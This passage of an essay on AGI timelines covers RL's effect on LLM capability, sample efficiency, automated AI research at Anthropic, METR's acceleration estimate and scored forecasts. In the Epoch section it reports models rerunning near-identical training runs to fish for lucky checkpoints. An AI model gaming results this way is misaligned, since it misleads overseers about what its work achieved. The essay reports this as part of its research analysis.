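Agents that act over many turns seem to gain more. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent to answer questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions required searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. Given 64 tries at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved 81 and the base agent 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base agent didn't, and failed one that the base agent solved. If training had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. On maths problems, which weren't part of the training, both solved 84.

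Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of tries grew, but their individual moves were no better. From the same position, the trained model made the better move only 46.8% of the time in a programming task and 42.8% of the time in a simple grid game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it made the better move about two-thirds of the time in both. The training had mainly improved recovery from errors, the skill that can make time horizons grow faster than exponentially.

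Making better use of old abilities can also produce a new one. Small errors accumulate over a long solution, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reducing them lets models reach solutions they couldn't reach before. If a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it will get all of them right about twice in ten billion tries, so 256 tries would almost certainly fail. At 98% per step, it succeeds on 13% of tries, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

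Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes existing solutions likelier depends on how many tries the base model is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof. Their result shows that short runs of reinforcement learning on small open models add little to what those models can solve in a few hundred tries. It is much weaker evidence about leading companies' models, whose training is far longer and whose base versions outsiders can't test.

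### From checkable to open-ended tasks

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis predicts that reinforcement learning will not generalise meaningfully beyond fields where verification is easy. Much of what people do falls outside those fields. Nobody can score a business strategy or a research direction, for example, on the day someone proposes it. Longer reasoning or feedback from another AI might help, but only by a fixed amount. Ruthenis expected trained models to become reliable tools in particular environments and to fail outside them. Ruthenis also doubts that AI will produce paradigm shifts, even in mathematics, because they aren't easy to verify. A program that can check a proof still can't determine whether a new concept will interest people in twenty years.

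Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to expect a ceiling. Evolution selected on whole lifetimes, so it could favor a small change to the brain that helped only after twenty years of thinking. AI training mostly selects for performance on single tasks that are short and easy to score. The resulting system should therefore be lopsided compared with a person, having gained mostly the abilities that are easiest to train. Demski agreed that people should expect an odd balance of abilities.

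In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. METR's finding that same month fits this, since its staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. But the gap can grow even when AI is improving quickly at both kinds of task. If success rises from 40% to 95% on verifiable tasks and from 20% to 50% on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 20 to 45 percentage points even though success on open-ended tasks more than doubles.

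There is also some evidence of transfer. The models in Yang's comparison had trained on competition maths. Where developers disclosed the training mix, physics made up at most about 1% of the data for nearly all the models. In sixteen of the twenty cases, the starting model already usually finished within the token limit, so finishing more answers could explain little of the change. In all sixteen, the trained model was right more often on physics, by about three percentage points on average. Physics answers are checkable too, but the solver first has to take the more open-ended step of deciding which principle applies and which effects to ignore. Nobody had scored that decision during training. Finding the idea for a new theorem is a similar step, and the theorems that AI has since proved are stronger evidence of the same kind.

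Developers can also make open-ended tasks easier to check. Sun and colleagues suggest scoring scientific work with rubrics, simulations and checks on individual steps. A simulation can still reward results that are better than any person's, but a rubric brings back the second of Demski's ceilings, because people have to write it and someone or something has to judge whether an answer meets it.

Ruthenis's claim therefore looks too strong for fields close to the ones models train on. There is little evidence of transfer to work whose value takes months or years to become clear, partly because such work is hard to measure.

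### Sample efficiency

People learn many things from a handful of examples, while AI systems usually need far more. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar was first trained on 971,000 human games, which is about eighteen years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. Demski once thought this weakness was fundamental to LLMs. On that view, the networks can't represent human concepts, so they have to memorise many cases where a person would use one generalisation.

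Demski changed his mind after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. With changes to the design and more passes through the same text, some of these models matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, which Demski's old view had implied was impossible. He thinks a better-funded effort might match GPT-4 with human-scale data, and adds that larger models generally learn more from each example. Perhaps the main limitation of LLMs, which are trained on text from across the internet, is that they are too small.

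Benson-Tilsen replied, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" He had predicted that within a few years, LLMs trained on 300 times less data probably wouldn't match the LLMs of the day. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. He had in mind a model trained on about ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by the age of 40.

BabyLM is evidence against the strong claim that these networks can't learn a language from human amounts of text. It's much weaker evidence about reasoning, which GPT-2 could barely do, and the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is Demski's guess.

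As of late 2026, models can learn efficiently from a prompt, but their training is still extremely inefficient. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human tester. In the robot puzzles of Sun and colleagues, the model made around 350,000 attempts before its breakthrough, based on the default of 48 puzzles per training step and 16 attempts at each. A person making one attempt a minute without sleeping would need about eight months to make that many.

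A model that needs thousands of examples can still be trained if a computer can generate puzzles and check the answers. This doesn't work when the relevant experience is scarce. A firm that has been through ten mergers has only ten examples to offer, too few for the model to learn much from.

### Continual learning

In June 2025, Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that LLMs' main limitation at work was that they don't improve with practice. A new employee may be nearly useless for months, but learns from mistakes and feedback. He compared working with an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. No notes would be good enough for someone to play well on the first attempt.

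Demski expects learning within the prompt to cover much of this. Models can process more and more text at once, and developers train them to do increasingly serious conceptual work in their chains of thought. The ARC-AGI-3 results support him to some extent, since GPT-6 Astra scored much higher when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. But those games are short compared with a career, and their rules are easy to put into words, unlike the skills in Patel's saxophone example.

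Continuing to train a model on the job is difficult because new training can damage old abilities. Zhai and colleagues trained one version of their search agent to imitate expert solutions to 200 problems. On questions that needed searches in sequence, this version solved three that the base agent couldn't, but failed seven that the base agent could solve. A version trained on the same problems with reinforcement learning lost only one, so the damage depends on the training method. An agent that learned every day for a year would still have to avoid such losses hundreds of times.

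Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that continual training would be enough. He thinks that if developers kept training an LLM the way they do now, it still wouldn't pick up analogies quickly, form new concepts or rework old ones as people do.

Patel still thinks models lack this ability, but he no longer expects this to delay superintelligence for long. In software, where an agent can write down most of what it needs to remember, notes and long prompts have been a better substitute than his saxophone example suggests.

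### Learned models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks LLMs are the wrong route to human-level AI. He argues that predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world behaves, and that without this knowledge a system can't plan by predicting the results of its actions. He wants systems to learn from video and other sensory data. Nobody can predict every pixel of a video, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, so his designs predict a more abstract description of what happens next. For example, a driver approaching a red light needs to know that the car ahead will stop, but can ignore the reflections on its bumper.

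One reply is that an LLM can write down a model of the world when a task requires one. Sun and colleagues trained their small model to write programs that calculate where a ball bouncing inside a container will be at a given time, even if the container moves or rotates. The model's success rate on the training problems rose from almost zero to about 70%. This physical understanding is narrow because it depends on equations that people had already published. Another reply is that many definitions of AGI, including Google DeepMind's, leave out physical work.

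LeCun's complaint fits some of the remaining weaknesses. In Yang's tests, five of the starting models correctly answered 85–91% of the maths problems they finished, but only 21–56% of the physics problems. Some of this gap may reflect a difference in difficulty rather than poor physical understanding. Misread images also caused most of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*. But the best models answered nearly all of its questions correctly on a single try, so their trouble with images looks more like a shrinking weakness than a barrier. Because the exam consists of questions, though, it's a poor guide to whether a model could plan its way through an unfamiliar kitchen.

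### The whack-a-mole argument

Demski has a possible fix for each of these gaps. At a live debate between him and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an attendee named Mateusz objected to this way of arguing by comparing it to debates about AI risk. In those debates, a pessimist names a danger, an optimist proposes a fix, and the pessimist names another danger. Mateusz argued that the optimist should eventually expect dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and that Demski should likewise expect LLMs to have shortcomings that nobody has named. He concluded that anyone who expects superintelligence soon needs a systematic understanding of intelligence, rather than a list of fixes.

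Demski replied that the first danger people miss in safety could kill everyone, whereas a company that fails to improve its model can try again. He called capability research "whack-a-mole with infinite retries", and added that developers don't have to solve every problem themselves if AI can take over the work partway through.

He is right that capability research doesn't need a complete theory in advance. But unlimited retries only make success likely eventually, and a forecast also requires an estimate of how long that will take. Suppose there are 200 gaps and developers make four fixes a year. If each fix closes one gap, they need fifty years. If each fix also closes a tenth of the gaps that remain, they need about thirty fixes, or seven and a half years. If fixing one gap helps close others, developers are building a growing general ability rather than a long list of patches.

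Experiments with small models show that it helps up to a point. After training on simple versions of the ball problems, Sun and colleagues' model solved 50–75% of slightly harder ones and almost none of the hardest. It could combine features it had practised separately, such as gravity and a moving container, 60–70% of the time. It solved almost no problems that required a different kind of insight, such as finding starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) likewise found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger versions and build solutions with structures they hadn't met in training. In maths, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on separate skills often didn't help with problems that combined them, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most cases where the problem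 needed a new strategy.

Benson-Tilsen thinks developers can keep fixing individual failures and will get systems that do more and more tasks. His objection is that these systems will still not be very creative, because nothing in this process trains them to be. He also points out that retrying is easy only for some problems. Developers test ideas in small training runs and rarely carry out the largest ones, so they mostly learn about faults that show up in small runs. If an ability takes years of accumulated experience to appear, they will learn very little from a small run about how to produce it.

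## Whether automated AI research makes the distinction matter less

Developers may not have to find the missing ideas unaided. If AI can do most of the work of AI research, it could speed up the search for abilities that it doesn't have itself. The argument runs:

1. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments.
2. AI can take over most of this work even if its competence is pattern-based.
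3. With that help, researchers will find the remaining ideas much faster.

Someone who accepts all of this can agree with the sceptics about today's models and still expect AGI within a few years.

Demski came to accept a version of this view partly through *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. He took from it that LLMs don't have to improve steadily at everything, because abilities that lag behind can catch up later if LLMs keep improving at the skills that matter most for AI research. LLMs might therefore keep some basic limitations compared with people and still be able to "take the wheel".

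Tsvi Benson-Tilsen can grant that AI will write nearly all the code and still reject the conclusion. He thinks that ten times as much spare time would not produce ten times as many deep ideas, and that working faster on the wrong thing doesn't help.

### What faster ideas would do to a forecast

The earlier two-branch example gave AGI a 1.4% chance within five years on the sceptic's branch, and 71% if it needs only two of Demski's ordinary ideas. The same formula shows what happens to both if ideas arrive faster:

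| Speed-up in the arrival of ideas | Three ideas, normally one per 10 years | Two ideas, normally one per 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 71% |
| 2 times | 8% | 96% |
| 3 times | 19% | over 99% |
| 10 times | 88% | almost 100% |

If automated research doubles the rate of new ideas, AGI within five years is nearly certain on Demski's assumptions but still unlikely on the sceptic's. With a tenfold speed-up, its probability even on the sceptic's assumptions is higher than the 70% assumed earlier for current methods at normal speed. Whether today's models reason or match patterns would then hardly matter, and the dispute would be about how much faster new ideas will come.

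That depends on what takes up the time between ideas. Suppose coding and experiments take up half of the average ten-year wait, and the other half goes on thinking, which AI doesn't help with. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, the wait falls to 5.5 years and the five-year chance rises only to 6%. Even if they were instant, the chance would rise only to the 8% in the table. But if coding and experiments take up 90% of the wait, the same tenfold speedup cuts it to 1.9 years and raises the chance to 49%.

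The speed-up could also grow. If ideas arrived twice as fast in the first year and that factor doubled every year, it would reach 32 in the fifth. Those five years would contain 62 years of research at the old pace, and the chance of finding all three ideas would be 95%. If the factor stayed at two, they would contain only ten years of research. Whether the speed-up will keep growing therefore matters more to a forecast than its current size.

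### How much of the work Claude does at Anthropic

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the daily code contributed per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

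The growth from under 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the level. If the work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, the company would do its research only 1.35 times as fast. Companies also tend to hand over the easiest work first. However, the 26% excludes the many tasks that Claude helps with but doesn't lead.

The amount of code a lab produces is a poor guide to how much research it produces. When Anthropic's code output had risen about eightfold, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much more productive its researchers had become. If they used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives a gain of the square root of eight, or 2.8 times. The gain is 2.3 to 2.7 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI-written code may also be wordier than human code, which would lower the estimate further. Kwa presents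 this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. One reader replied that AI lets people test more product ideas but that they find good ones about as often as before, an objection of the same form as Benson-Tilsen's.

Anthropic also surveyed its staff in April 2026, and they estimated that AI sped up their coding fourfold on average, according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. A METR study had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times among other programmers, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about overall risk. METR saw problems with the sample and the framing of the questions, and its own research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to surveys like this.

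### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

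Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

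METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. One possible cause is that Anthropic was late in scaling up reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other developers go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

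Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR and Anthropic used the same internal data, so their agreement can't replace figures from a second company.

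Doubling overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Capability grows through larger training runs and through better methods, which Anthropic calls compute multipliers because they have the same effect as extra computing power. If each normally contributes half of the growth and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a speed-up of two to three times.

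Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as people's work. If the two are equally important and computing power doesn't grow any faster, the contribution of labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's estimate for today is roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, although such self-reports have the weaknesses that METR pointed out in May.

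Cotra describes a tenfold gain as a time warp in which every researcher at Anthropic lives through ten days for each day outside. Benson-Tilsen would doubt that these researchers would have ten times as many deep ideas. Cotra's calculation can't show that they would, because it starts from progress on a capability index and estimates how much labour of the usual kind would produce it. A hundred small improvements to the training recipe could account for the whole acceleration.

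METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks, where sceptics also expect pattern-based systems to improve. The sceptic's five-year chance stays at 1.4% if deep ideas aren't speeding up, and rises to about 5.5% if they are speeding up as much as everything else, assuming AI accounts for a 1.7-times speedup. Today's acceleration therefore changes the sceptic's forecast little unless it grows.

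Cotra thinks automated research may improve AI quickly, and notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her account also includes the main reason to doubt this, which is that better AI adds labour, but ideas get harder to find and experiments still need computing power. Growth compounds only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than using up the easy discoveries slows it down.

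### Giving AI a whole research question

AI is already good at research when a program can calculate a score for success. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. In other experiments, AI agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small models. Finding a missing idea is less suited to this kind of scoring, because the researcher also has to decide what to measure and when to give up.

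In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble those a model was trained on. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

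The graders gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Apart from getting help with one software bug, the agents had done all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. This surprised the project's collaborators, because nine of the eleven had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

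The trouble began when those hypotheses failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, based on small experiments, and never resumed the search, although it had 110 hours left. It then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats. One grader observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

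The test has limits. It covered only two papers, and the graders had coauthored the evaluation and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Members of the core team had also publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way, so the result doesn't depend on a single model or set of tools. Some failures, such as losing track of the deadline, look fixable with ordinary training. Giving up early is a more serious problem for the bypass argument, because a search for a rare idea will consist mostly of failed attempts.

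Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent something that people had recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of AI chip time to devise a new training technique. The target was SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Sol's technique, which it seems to have adapted from existing methods, achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after allowing for how much it slowed training, or 35% on a generous assessment. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

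Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If people have to check every result for problems like this, automated research saves them much less time.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which were newer and evidently knew about SDPO, still didn't fully match it. This counts against a simple version of the sceptics' view, in which AI lacks only the idea, because these models had the idea but had trouble making it work.

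The comparison holds the models to a high standard because SDPO is an idea that succeeded, and a typical human researcher trying to invent a training method with the same resources would often fail too. Fable 5's score may also be too low because, as Kirgis and colleagues report, Anthropic deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research. The GPT-5.6 Sol result doesn't have this problem.

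*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its system, The AI Scientist, chose its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the system's developers submitted three papers, one of which passed. At that rate, three average papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance.

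### The AI Futures Project's change of forecast

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In August, the median forecasts for an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's programmers, had been November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. In November, all three thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive during 2027.

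Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason. They estimate that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate, which puts the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged that the world was moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% in their August model.

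They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. The simplest is a straight-line extension of the recent growth in AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. This gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty about the inputs. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. None of these estimates assumes that automation will speed up progress any further.

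The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the August model. It was the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher after the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the date later, because it ruled out many of the futures with the fastest growth.

Keeping only the simulations that match the evidence is sound if the model is basically right. But the model gave the actual outcome less than a 4% chance, which is also evidence that something in the model is wrong. If so, the remaining simulations may match November by accident. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the model's inputs and its structure, and call their analysis highly preliminary. They infer that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently added more to AI's usefulness in research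 than earlier points did, but they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the model missed this.

Several of the methods also rely on data from the same company. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is 1.3 times, the low end of what METR considers unsurprising, AI's share would be only about 1.2 times, and most of the reason for the new forecast would disappear. Revising the forecast was a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but the forecast now depends heavily on an estimate whose basis is mostly secret.

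### Is research taste general reasoning?

The bypass argument works if AI can acquire research taste by learning patterns. But if research taste requires general reasoning, the forecast assumes the ability whose existence is in dispute.

Some research judgement can probably be learned from patterns. A leading AI company runs a very large number of experiments, most of which end in a measurable result, and a model trained on those results could learn which kinds of change tend to work. Anthropic has tested something close to this by stopping real research sessions at difficult points and comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

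But in those sessions a person had already chosen the question and brought the work to that point. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to make those choices themselves. They began with sensible ideas and made reasonable local corrections, but they never reconsidered the whole approach. The coauthors disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get locked into a belief. The missing step, inventing a new way to see a problem after the old ones have failed, is close to what Benson-Tilsen means by making and remaking concepts.

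AI reviewers might help developers train this skill. They found many of the faults that the human graders found, so a developer could reward agents for research that the reviewers accept. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so reviewers that reject everything would have done just as well on them.

Extrapolating from ordinary taste to the best human taste also assumes that the best researchers have more of the same ability that ordinary ones have. In the simulations that match the 1.7 figure, AI typically had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. On Benson-Tilsen's account, the median researcher never has a deep idea. Thousands of AI researchers at that level could improve training methods very quickly without producing any deep ideas. That many AIs might still produce some if they explored many different directions, but copies of one model are likely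 to think alike and make similar mistakes.

The same difficulty arises with the Superhuman AI Researcher, defined as an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. If AGI requires deep ideas that only people can have, a company that wanted AGI would be foolish to keep the AI instead of the people. So a forecast of this milestone for 2027 assumes either that AI will be able to have such ideas about AI research, or that the research doesn't require them. The bypass argument requires a weaker assumption, since AI could greatly speed up human researchers without being able to replace the best of them.

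Epoch's method could help separate the two kinds of taste. Researchers could give AI the same resources to rediscover a range of recent inventions, some small changes to known methods and others real departures, and measure how human teams do on both. If taste is mostly learned patterns, AI should catch up with people on the small changes well before the departures. If it catches up on both at about the same time, researchers would have much less reason to think that deep ideas will keep arriving at their old pace.

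## What each side predicted and what happened

Forecasters on both sides have written down predictions since early 2025, and many can now be checked. Sceptics were right that AI would have little effect on the economy by now, and mostly right that training on checkable tasks would do less for open-ended work, but they were wrong about agents. Almost everyone was wrong about mathematics, including people who thought AGI might come soon.

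### Scoring a forecast before its deadline

A simple count of correct and incorrect predictions in December 2026 would be unfair to sceptics. A prediction that something won't happen by 2030 can be proved wrong before then, but it can't be proved right until 2030. The reverse is true of a prediction that it will happen. Forecasts of a number on a given date are fairer to compare, because they can turn out too high or too low.

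The same rule can apply to everyone's predictions. Each prediction is compared, as its author worded it, with events up to December 2026, and later explanations earn no credit. A prediction whose deadline has not passed stays open unless events have already contradicted it.

### Forecasts with numbers

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026 he scored his own and other people's forecasts against what had happened. He found that superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly. Anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

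| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
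| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both benchmarks but still greatly underestimated progress. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

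To see how much the second mistake matters, suppose a model's odds of answering correctly triple every six months. Its score would rise from 2% to 6%, 16%, 36%, 62%, 83% and then 94%. A forecaster who saw only the first two gains, and expected another ten points every six months, would predict 56% for the date when the score reaches 94%.

The rows of the table aren't independent. Test scores, time horizons and revenue all rise when models improve, so someone who misjudged the pace of improvement would be wrong about all of them. The table therefore shows something closer to one large error than to six separate ones. Most of its measures also come from checkable tasks, where sceptics expect progress too. Revenue is harder for them to explain, because customers decide for themselves whether the work is worth paying for. But Ruthenis expected LLMs to become very useful tools, which customers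 would also pay for.

A few forecasts were too fast. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may prove too high. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, but events as a whole had moved at 70–90% of its pace when Todd wrote, so that a year of progress in the scenario would take 13 to 17 months. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts, and notes that it described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. Its most dramatic predictions are for 2027 and later, so they can't be judged yet.

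Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Ruthenis likewise predicted that AI would replace surprisingly few workers. Since both sides expected small economic effects, the result doesn't favour either. It does count against anyone who would infer economic effects directly from benchmark scores.

Valentine (2025) made a sceptical forecast in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, guessing that by 2028 people would be saying that timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but that AGI was still just around the corner. Valentine compared this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. If 2028 feels basically like mid-2025, Valentine wants people worried about AI doom to stop and reconsider. Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today", so people may disagree in 2028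 about whether the condition holds. The forecast is still open, but in November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, the opposite of the slippage Valentine expected.

### Ruthenis on models, training and agents

*A Bear Case* is a better test of the pattern-based view, because Ruthenis derived its predictions from that view. Ruthenis said the piece wasn't really a timeline, and most of its predictions have no date.

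The essay predicted diminishing returns from larger models. GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and the pattern would continue through GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, with subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps". This looked right for about a year. OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 disappointed many people. Then in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster, and GPT-6 Astra did well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where GPT-5.5 had scored almost nothing. That improvement was not subtle, though practice on similar games may explain some of it.

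A defender could say that Ruthenis was talking about size. The essay pictured GPT-6 as a model about 10,000 times larger, which OpenAI might train by 2029, and much of the progress since has come from better methods. But the essay also said that no known way of improving models would be enough for AGI, and it expected little from reinforcement learning, the main alternative to making models larger.

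Ruthenis's prediction that such training would do little outside easily checked fields has held up better, and it describes 2025 well. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* recalls that models trained to reason became much better at maths, logic and coding, but still couldn't book a flight or organise an event that worked. By January 2026, many people thought that Claude Opus 4.5 and the agent products built around it were changing this. The evidence since then is mixed, showing some transfer to neighbouring fields but little to work that nobody can score quickly.

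Ruthenis's claim about agents has held up badly. In March 2025 Ruthenis thought LLMs were as terrible at staying on target through long tasks as they had been in the GPT-3.5 era. In Ruthenis's view, software agents broke down once a codebase became complex enough, game-playing agents got stuck in loops, and memorising more templates was helping only slowly. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, and the best models were finishing unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most human testers.

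The most extreme example is a mathematical proof that Claude helped write as computer code. The code fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and it compiles without errors. In one way this is easier than writing ordinary software, which can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, because the computer checks whether each step of the proof is valid. But an agent that breaks down on complex codebases could not have produced it.

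Ruthenis made one prediction about AGI's date, a guess that it would take 5–15 years, because current methods wouldn't get there but only a few further insights were missing. That range, 2030 to 2040, is still unresolved. It includes Lifland's December 2025 median for automated coding and Erdil's median for full automation, so Ruthenis's dates were never far from those of forecasters who took current methods much more seriously.

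### What people expected from mathematics

Ruthenis made an exception for mathematics. Longer chains of thought might lead to maths "being solved", though Ruthenis expected they wouldn't. If they did, Ruthenis would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of the predictions might be invalid.

The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected slower progress still. Their median date for the solution of a Millennium-style problem was 2054, roughly 29 years away, but it took 21 months. A median leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, so the researchers weren't ruling out 2026, but few of them can have thought it likely.

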